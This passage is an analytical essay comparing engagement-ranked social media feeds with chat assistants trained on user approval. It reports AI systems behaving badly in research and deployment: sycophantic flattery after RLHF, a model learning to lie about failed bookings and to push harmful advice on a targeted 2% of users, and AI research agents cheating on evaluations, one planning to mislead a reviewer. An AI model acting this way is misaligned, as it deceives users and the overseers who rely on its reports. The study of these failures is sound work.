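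The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it over the default, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than those who started on the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found the asymmetry, but they acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. They also call the switch an "initial exposure" to the algorithm, which is a stretch. Twitter had introduced ranking in 2016, so many of these people had probably used the ranked feed before they turned it off. An experiment that turned ranking on and later off for the same people would answer most of these questions.

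The asymmetry weakens one conclusion from the 2020 experiments. The Facebook users who were switched to a chronological feed had spent years with a ranked one, and they kept the pages and groups they had joined because of it. Their political attitudes didn't change, but the ranked feed may already have affected those attitudes in a way the experiment couldn't reverse. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this may also be why a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce polarization. People who leave lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking.

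But the asymmetry gives much less support to the claim that ranking makes the parties hate each other, because affective polarization didn't rise in the one experiment that switched a ranking on. Critics of the 2020 studies can reasonably say that the studies might have missed a lasting change in opinions, but they need other evidence to say the same about hostility. Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 were also very different platforms. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, whose commentary on the Piccardi study appears in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, warn that findings from one platform may not hold on another, or on the same one a few years later.

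### Engagement or other choices by X

The rightward shift may have been deliberate. Elon Musk had owned Twitter for more than six months when the experiment began, and he endorsed Trump about a year later. The shift could also be a side effect of ranking by engagement, if conservative posts happened to draw more responses.

Ranking shifted the feed modestly toward conservative posts. They made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%, so the ranked feed still had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. The sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one.

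Several findings suggest that ranking by engagement explains the feed's conservative lean. On average, posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes and about five times as many comments as those in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. Epstein and colleagues found that the posts drawing the most engagement across X in 2024 expressed values closer to those of Republican users than to those of Democrats. A ranker that learned from those totals would favor conservative posts even if no one designed it to. Quattrociocchi, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), also interprets the change in opinions as a by-product of competition for attention.

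Other findings suggest that the company itself influenced what the feed showed. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, studied real users' feeds from shortly before Twitter became X. They linked an account's visibility in the ranked feed to attention from Musk himself. They also found that businesses, government officials and others whom Twitter had verified under its old system got less exposure than unverified accounts or those that paid for a subscription. Musk's attention could raise an account's visibility by sending his huge audience to it, in which case the ranking would still be responding to engagement. The lower exposure of the old verified accounts is harder to explain that way, though their posts may also have been duller.

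The treatment of news shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The ranked feed had 4.8 percentage points fewer posts from liberal news outlets than the chronological feed, and 1.8 points fewer from conservative ones. Both shares fell by more than half, but the chronological feed had more liberal news, so demoting news in general tilted the feed to the right. An engagement ranker would demote news outlets because they post all day and most of their posts get little response, but a company that disliked the traditional media would demote them too.

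The ranking also did not push every user in the same direction. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi found that for far-left users, Twitter amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by about 22%. It seemed to reduce posts from right-leaning accounts by 11%, but with only 51 far-left participants, this second result could easily be chance. These figures cover accounts people already followed, while Gauthier and colleagues also counted posts from accounts people did not follow. A ranking could therefore favor the accounts a left-wing user follows and still show her conservative accounts that are new to her.

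Ranking by engagement probably explains a good part of the shift, mainly because the tilt seems to predate Musk's ownership. How much X's other decisions added is unknown. X could find out by giving some users a feed ranked only by predicted engagement, with no special treatment for any account, and comparing it with the normal feed. The result would still depend on how the ranking weights different kinds of engagement, since a feed that rewards arguments may favor different politics from one that rewards approval.

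## Feeds rebuilt to rank by something other than engagement

Outside researchers can't rewrite X's ranking formula, but they can build their own feeds to test whether a different objective gives a different result. Two teams ran large tests during the 2024 presidential election. One built feeds from scratch on Bluesky, and the other reordered feeds that Facebook, X and Reddit had already ranked.

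### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky is a smaller network, similar to Twitter, that publishes its code and lets outside developers supply feeds. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used it. They randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for eight weeks:

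- The engagement feed started from the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, and picked the ones closest to what the user had engaged with before.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first. It drew on Bluesky's general stream of posts, whereas most chronological feeds show only accounts the user follows.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the same popular posts as the engagement feed but changed the order of those about politics and social issues. It moved toxic posts down, meaning posts rude enough to make someone leave a discussion, and moved constructive ones up. It also moved down posts by anyone who posted more than five times in a day.

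The penalty for toxicity was mild, to judge by the formula that the researchers used in a pilot:

score = ln(likes) × (0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)) / (P(toxic) + P(constructive))

Each P is the probability that a classifier gives the post. A plainly constructive post with 1,000 likes scores about 7.05, and a plainly toxic post needs about 1,480 likes to match it. This small handicap reduced the share of toxic posts in the top 250 from 4.3%, when the researchers ranked by likes alone, to 2.8%, close to the 2.9% on Bluesky as a whole.

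According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the experiment's engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it. The diversified feed had less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed. The chronological feed came closest to what people on Bluesky were posting.

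Brady and colleagues had built the engagement feed themselves, so they could also see which part of it brought in the toxic posts. At the peak, 15.8% of posts from accounts the user didn't follow were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from accounts the user followed. Popularity among strangers was apparently the larger problem. This fits the claim in the internal memo on Facebook's 2018 change that the extra weight on close friends did some good.

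### Hostility seen in others and hostility felt

Each week, participants rated how warmly they thought their own party's supporters felt towards the other party, and how warmly the other party's supporters felt towards theirs. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. These ratings measure beliefs about other people, so a Democrat could come to believe that most Democrats loathe Republicans without loathing Republicans any more herself. On Bluesky in November 2024, that belief may also have been correct.

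The evidence on people's own feelings is weaker. Brady and colleagues had planned to make partisan animosity a main outcome, but they made it exploratory after the journal's referees warned them, before the experiment, that the sample was too small. One referee noted that the original design could detect effects of about 0.10 SD or more, while Levy's Facebook experiment had found 0.03 to 0.06 SD, one of the larger effects in this literature. A referee of the finished study wrote that the chronological feed also reduced people's own animosity. But a significant result from a study this small probably exaggerates the effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found no such difference on X with a larger sample. Participants' positions on issues such as abortion and gun control did not become more extreme with the engagement feed.

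Some of the results on perceptions went the wrong way for the researchers' theory, in which people infer what is normal from what their feed shows them. Before the election, people with the engagement feed saw more toxic content but guessed that it made up less of Bluesky, by 3.75 percentage points, than people with the chronological feed did. They also thought that others would find toxic political posts less acceptable, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. (Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that these users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts, which is the reverse of what the study's supplement reports.)

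The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The number of logins didn't differ, but the researchers required everyone to log in twice a day and engage with something at least three times a week. The experiment therefore can't show how much use a company would lose by adopting the diversified feed.

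### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues measured use under more natural conditions. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge installed a browser extension. Before posts from Facebook, X or Reddit appeared on screen, the extension sent each batch to the researchers' server, where one of five programs reordered it. The team chose three of the programs through a competition judged by academics and added two that used text classifiers from Google. A control group's posts went through the same server unchanged.

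Several of the rankers drew on bridging-based ranking, which favors posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. X uses it to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading posts. Suppose a model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how valuable Democrats and Republicans would find two posts. An attack on Republicans gets 5 from Democrats and 1 from Republicans, while a report on drug prices gets 3 from both. Both posts average 3, but a bridging ranker can use the lower of each post's two scores, which puts the report (3) above the attack (1), whereas engagement ranking could easily favor the attack.

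The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level. A negative number in the last column means a worse experience.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | Users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as reasoning, compassion and respect | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
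| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or the user's expectations of a source | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones predicted to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* |
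| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

All five estimates point towards less polarization, but the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to pure bridging, had the smallest estimated effect. This could be due to chance or to flawed implementation, because the team never systematically checked the language model's predictions of what each party would like.

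The 1.5-degree narrowing of the gap is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the change in the broader index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends from each party, is significant. About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. That lowers affective polarization, but a Republican who has come to think less of Republicans does not obviously feel warmer towards anyone. General trust in other people rose slightly, which suggests that participants hadn't simply come to think less of everyone.

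The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found on X. But the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, while the figure from X counts only warmth towards the other party. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from warmth towards the other party, the comparable figure is roughly 0.7 degrees, a third of the effect on X. The smaller effect is unsurprising, since most of these rankers didn't single out partisan hostility and participants kept the new feeds for months.

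The researchers found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds had extra news. They found no significant effect on well-being either. That estimate was almost exactly zero and precise enough to make an improvement of more than about 0.035 standard deviations (SD) unlikely. Leaving Facebook altogether in 2020 had improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD, though on a different index.

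Users reported a slightly worse experience. The survey asked whether they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be depressing, and both rankers added posts from accounts the user did not follow. Add News improved relations between the parties but left users a little less satisfied, so a company that ranked by satisfaction surveys instead of engagement might well reject it.

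The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic feed had the best overall results, with less polarization and no significant loss in user experience. It neither added nor deleted posts, so it mostly reordered what people would have seen anyway.

These new objectives are also proxies, and some went wrong in familiar ways. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly detected long comments. On Bluesky, the diversified feed rewarded constructive posts but showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed. One reason was that about 10% of the posts labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, so the engagement feed promoted them. Another was that the diversified feed penalized the most prolific posters, who wrote a lot of reasoned political commentary as well as a lot of abuse, and the penalty removed both.

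All of the redesigned feeds still used engagement. The diversified feed on Bluesky used it to choose candidate posts and to rank nonpolitical posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge started from the first few dozen posts that each platform's own ranker had picked. These experiments therefore support adding to an engagement objective more than replacing it.

### What a less hostile feed costs in use

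Facebook's staff found that activity didn't change when the company stopped counting angry reactions, so making a feed less hostile doesn't always reduce engagement. Stray and colleagues report that their rankers reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but increased time on X by 0.32. They conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best available compromise between profit and the public good.

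The paper presents these figures as averages across all five rankers, but they are nearly identical to the averages it gives elsewhere for the two bridging rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of 0.13 on X. One ranker, Diverse Approval, reduced time on X by half a minute.

The changes in time spent look tiny partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and under two on Reddit. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking increased time on X by about 16% but reduced it by about 12% on Reddit and 7% on Facebook, and even a 7% loss would matter to any company.

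The increase on X may not be real. Before the rankers started, the control group spent more time on X than the other groups (6.5 minutes a day against 5.6) and less on Facebook (10.4 against 11.4). These gaps were small enough to be chance, and a few very heavy users could have produced them. Such gaps tend to shrink by themselves, and the researchers' method, which compares changes over time, would count the shrinkage as an effect of the rankers, producing an apparent gain on X and an apparent loss on Facebook, as observed. It wouldn't explain the loss on Reddit, where the control group had started slightly ahead. The researchers have no explanation for the pattern.

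The clearest evidence of a cost to platforms is still that users spent less time on them and saw fewer ads when Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts. Toxicity was evidently earning the platforms they studied money. In a separate survey experiment, the same researchers found that toxic content arouses curiosity, which may explain why people look at it even when it does them no good. However, the related study of mental health found that hiding it doesn't reliably benefit them.

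Hiding posts may reduce use more than reordering them does, because it leaves people with less to read. The next table compares feed changes for which researchers measured both use and feelings about the parties.

| Change to the feed | Use | Feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed (Facebook, 2020) | Time down about 21% | No significant effect |
| No reshared posts (Facebook, 2020) | Time down about 5% | No significant effect |
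| Hostile political posts moved down (X, 2024) | No significant change in one version of the paper, less time in another | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (2024–25) | Facebook down 7%, Reddit down 12%, X up 16% | Polarization down 0.042 SD |
| Add News (2024–25) | Facebook down 7%, no significant change on X or Reddit | Polarization down 0.044 SD |

The comparison is rough because the studies cover different platforms, years and kinds of user. The chronological feed reduced use by far the most and had no measurable effect on relations between the parties. The changes that targeted what posts contained reduced use less and did more to improve those relations. So it seems a company can reduce hostility with a fairly small loss of engagement if it changes how hostile posts are ranked instead of switching off ranking altogether.

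Laboratory experiments on simulated platforms add little to this. Stray and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive and doubt that they apply to real platforms, where people choose when to log in and what to read.

### Whether 0.03 standard deviations matters

The effect reduced the average gap between participants' ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees, from about 40. The challenge team compares this with a national trend of 0.6 degrees a year and describes the effect as reversing about two and a half years of rising polarization. The effect equals a little over one year of the trend that Allcott and colleagues used, which was 0.021 SD a year.

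The effect is also nearly the same size as the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020, which wasn't significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes and don't report such a correction. Their polarization result might not have been significant after one either. The estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, which is reassuring, but the rankers shared one control group, so the five results aren't independent.

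A small shift in an average can have a larger effect at the extremes. Suppose hostility follows a normal distribution and everyone's falls by 0.03 SD. The share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average drops from 2.28% to 2.12%, a reduction of about 7%, or roughly 160,000 people among 100 million users. But nobody has shown that the most hostile users respond like everyone else. Support for violence, which is the reason to worry about them, also didn't fall in this experiment.

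Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives three reasons to expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. The first and strongest is that the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of only eight or nine minutes a day on the three platforms, so for many people it changed less than a tenth of what they saw. Even so, ten times the exposure wouldn't necessarily have ten times the effect.

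The second is that people who feel less hostile may share less hostile material, which would affect their friends in turn. If each unit of change in one person's feelings produces a further r units among the people who read her posts, the total is:

total effect = direct effect / (1 − r)

With a direct effect of 0.03 SD, the total effect is about 0.04 SD if r is 0.2 and 0.06 SD if r is 0.5. For the total to reach 0.3 SD, r would have to be 0.9, meaning that nearly all of the hostility in one person's feelings came from other people's posts. The evidence on r is mixed. In the toxic-content experiment, people who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it, but on Bluesky, changing the feed had no significant effect on what people posted.

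The third reason, which could matter more than the other two, is that politicians, journalists and others who post for an audience would adapt to the new ranking. If European parties became more negative because the 2018 ranking rewarded it, a ranking that rewarded broad appeal might have made them less so. But a campaign could also learn to write attacks in the calm, reasoned tone that the bridging classifiers reward, or to present a party line as a touching personal story. Participants in these experiments saw posts by people who didn't know the rankers existed, so the experiments didn't test how well the rankers work when people try to game them.

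Some members of the challenge team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, so anyone can choose such a feed. This will show whether people keep using one when nobody pays them to. It probably won't show what happens when a whole platform changes, because the people who choose a less hostile feed will be a minority, and authors will have little reason to write for them.

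## Chat assistants trained on user approval

People wrote the formulas that turned predictions into a ranking in the feeds discussed so far. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT have no formula for a good answer, so they collect people's judgements of answers and train a model to predict them. The assistant's objective is therefore learned from data. If the judges like being agreed with, the assistant can learn sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them when it shouldn't.

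### How an assistant learns what people like

A company starts with a language model trained on a huge amount of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses people's judgements in three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. The reward model can then score any answer, including ones nobody has rated.
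3. The assistant answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the usual version of the second step, the scores have to fit the choices people made:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores would each win half the time, and an answer that is one point ahead would win 73% of the time. The third step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal solution to this trade-off:

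new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original assistant flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and people prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 55% of the time. The flattering answer then scores only 0.2 points more. If the answers don't differ in any other way, training has this effect:

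| Strength of training (β) | Flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

A slight preference among raters can thus become a strong habit in the assistant, even though no rater asked for an assistant that flatters nearly everybody. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, reward models often gave agreement higher scores than correction, and this changed the assistant's behavior in every configuration they tried.

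How much raters prefer agreement is less clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of human judgements. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in two of them and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is not a flaw. But when users made unsound moral claims, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Annotators for the third collection, which covered five countries, slightly favored the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends a good deal on who is judging and how they understand the task.

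Facebook's staff chose to give a long comment 30 points. A reward model can learn to score flattery highly without any developer assigning points to it, because flattery was correlated with approval in the training data. A developer wouldn't find this preference even by reading every line of the training code.

People still set some weights, because companies often combine several reward signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta assistant whose developers gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3 and users' approval up to 0.3. The developers set the weight on approval without knowing which habits it would reward.

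Some companies use a language model to grade answers against written criteria, and these criteria can also reward flattery without naming it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it.

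### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it flattered them. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges more serious problems, including answers that fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

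The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

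An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone choosing it. Suppose the main reward model scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while a second model, which predicts users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the main model has 90% of the weight and the second has 10%, the candid answer scores 0.6 points higher overall (0.9 − 0.3). If the weights change to 70% and 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher (0.9 − 0.7).

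Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back each day. But some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

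Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

Trial users liked a model that the public hated within a day, perhaps because the people who complained loudest weren't typical. A thumbs-up also rates only one answer, and praise that is pleasant once can grate by the tenth time. OpenAI said that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

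Withdrawing the April update didn't end the problem. OpenAI went back to a March version that was better at maths and coding than earlier ones, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, also counted it among the "too sycophant-y" updates. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The April update probably explains few of these cases, since it was available for only a few days. The count also doesn't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

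### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what a model might learn from thumbs-up ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards the highest-rated answers and away from the lowest-rated.

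| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit, including drug use and violence |
| Booking a trip with a broken booking tool | Not hearing about the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
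| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

This took only a few rounds. The most worrying result came when the researchers made 2% of the users in the first setting reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from the descriptions it was given, and encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 100 of its conversations would include about two bad ones. The model scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before the training.

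The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful advice, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, which could make a developer overconfident. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, though, filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking but led it to talk users out of their trips, which the filter had more trouble recognising as harmful.

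These results show what behavior training can produce if some users reward it, but they don't measure how many real users do. The researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves, and they call the setting with harmful advice unrealistic. They also told the model that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent, although it still identified these users when they removed that hint. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

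### A test with real users and heart reactions

Han and colleagues later ran an experiment on real users of Meta's assistant. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction (a heart), which users gave to about one answer in a thousand. They trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on this prediction, and randomly assigned users to them.

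| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, but it also began to end conversations for no reason. Users often give a heart as they leave, so answers containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one. Developers had not rewarded the word itself, but with the highest weight on hearts, the assistant sometimes said goodbye in answer after answer while the user was still typing.

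The helpfulness score is also a proxy, because it came from another reward model trained on the judgements of paid annotators. Han and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or whether users were better off. But they found that their heart predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, which is a concern in a signal used to train an assistant.

### Whether flattery leaves people worse off

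Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, come closest to measuring the harm. They first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault. The models took the author's side 51% of the time. (The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did, seems to be an average gap in percentage points, since people's rate on these posts was zero.)

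In an experiment reported in a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant, randomly assigning each person to a flattering or a non-flattering version. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points. Yet they trusted the assistant more, were more inclined to use it again, and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

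This is good evidence that users can prefer an answer that worsens their judgement. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the researchers asked about intentions immediately after one conversation, and some participants may have been in the right. Such an answer also harms the friend who never gets an apology. User ratings leave that person out, much as satisfaction surveys about a feed leave out the people attacked in it.

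The evidence that the GPT-4o update was a proxy failure is incomplete. OpenAI trained on a measurable proxy, users' ratings, and the people who tried the update preferred it, though the company published no figures. An alternative was clearly available, since OpenAI restored an earlier version within days. But nobody measured users' welfare with both versions, so the case for harm depends on the company's own verdict and on what Cheng and colleagues found with other models.

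The cause is the least certain part because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison with only the thumbs signal removed. The Meta experiment isolated the effect of training on approval, and more approval came with lower helpfulness scores. Proxy failure therefore seems the most likely explanation for what happened with GPT-4o, but only OpenAI can run the test that could settle the question.

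### Return visits as a goal

A company could also train an assistant to bring people back, which would make it much more like a feed. Companies are publicly known to use return visits to choose between models, but not as a direct reward in training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. A spokesperson told them that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

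Choosing the best of a handful of versions optimises a model far less than thousands of training steps do, but the effect can add up over many releases. Meta went further and trained on hearts, partly because they predicted return visits. New users whose share of hearted answers was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. However, Han and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that says goodbye too early could reduce use in the long run.

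OpenAI has also found that users can like an assistant less when it flatters them less. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and better at responding to people in distress, but some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and circulated a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI now lets people choose a friendlier personality. The company clearly still had a commercial incentive to please users after the April update, though none of this proves that it made its models more sycophantic again.

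### Sycophancy in newer models

Models now vary widely in how often they agree with users when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw out such agreement, and the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models near zero. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these aren't the rates ordinary users would see. But the spread suggests that training on human judgements doesn't inevitably produce a high rate.

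Placing a short profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by seven percentage points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had suspected in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, and this controlled test found the same problem. The profiles were synthetic, though, and more detailed than what an assistant may know about a real person.

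Developers who know to look for flattery can also penalise it directly. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which amounts to subtracting points for such agreement. OpenAI has tried something similar. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, reports that the company's documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal aimed at sycophancy.

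AI systems are beginning to find such fixes themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of AI agents to work on ten kinds of bad behavior, including giving in to a user's false belief. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and built on whatever scored best. For sycophancy, nearly all their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In single runs, the agents closed 23% to 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Their best method beat the ideas of experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each but no chance to revise.

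The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to a larger model, but most of the gap remained. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would last through further training on other goals, such as users' approval. Their agents also worked on factual beliefs, which are easier to grade than whether someone should apologise to a friend.

Monitoring software caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts across the ten problems. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to get another chance at a higher score, but one planned to copy the format of a sycophancy test into its training data and describe this to the reviewer as something more general.

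## Where the comparison with learned training objectives holds and where it fails

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often treat social media as an early example of what they fear. In *AI Regulation*, an opening statement to a US Senate hearing, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the core problem is AI systems pursuing objectives that people have specified wrongly. His example was social media. Companies trained algorithms to maximise clicks, he said, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users. This is an argument from precedent, and in full it runs:

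1. A platform optimised a measurable proxy.
2. Users fared worse for it.
3. The optimisation was the cause.
4. AI training shares the features that mattered.
5. So we should expect similar failures in AI.

Facebook optimised a proxy in 2018, though not a single fixed number, because its formula had many terms and staff kept changing it. AI companies also combine several reward signals and adjust them between releases, which makes the two cases more alike.

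It is less clear that users fared worse because of the ranking. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), on Russell's *Human Compatible*, criticises Russell for basing his case about future AI on present harms for which the evidence is weak, such as algorithms radicalising the young. Later experiments partly support this criticism, since replacing or removing people's feeds in 2020 had no significant effect on affective polarization. But they also support the more modest claim that some feeds left users a little worse off than a better ranking would have, which is all the argument from precedent needs.

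This modest premise supports only a modest conclusion about AI. A sceptic could argue that feeds are a partly reassuring precedent, because companies optimised a crude proxy on billions of people for years and the measured effects on party feeling are a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The best reply is that a feed ranker is a weak optimiser, since it can only reorder posts that other people have written, and that stronger optimisation of a bad proxy does more damage. Whether stronger optimisation does more damage depends on why proxies fail.

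### Goodhart's four kinds

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimising a proxy can stop serving the target. Each has a plausible example in the feed or chat cases.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the target plus some error, so picking high scores also picks large errors | Users wanted 65% of the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed and 63% of those in the chronological one |
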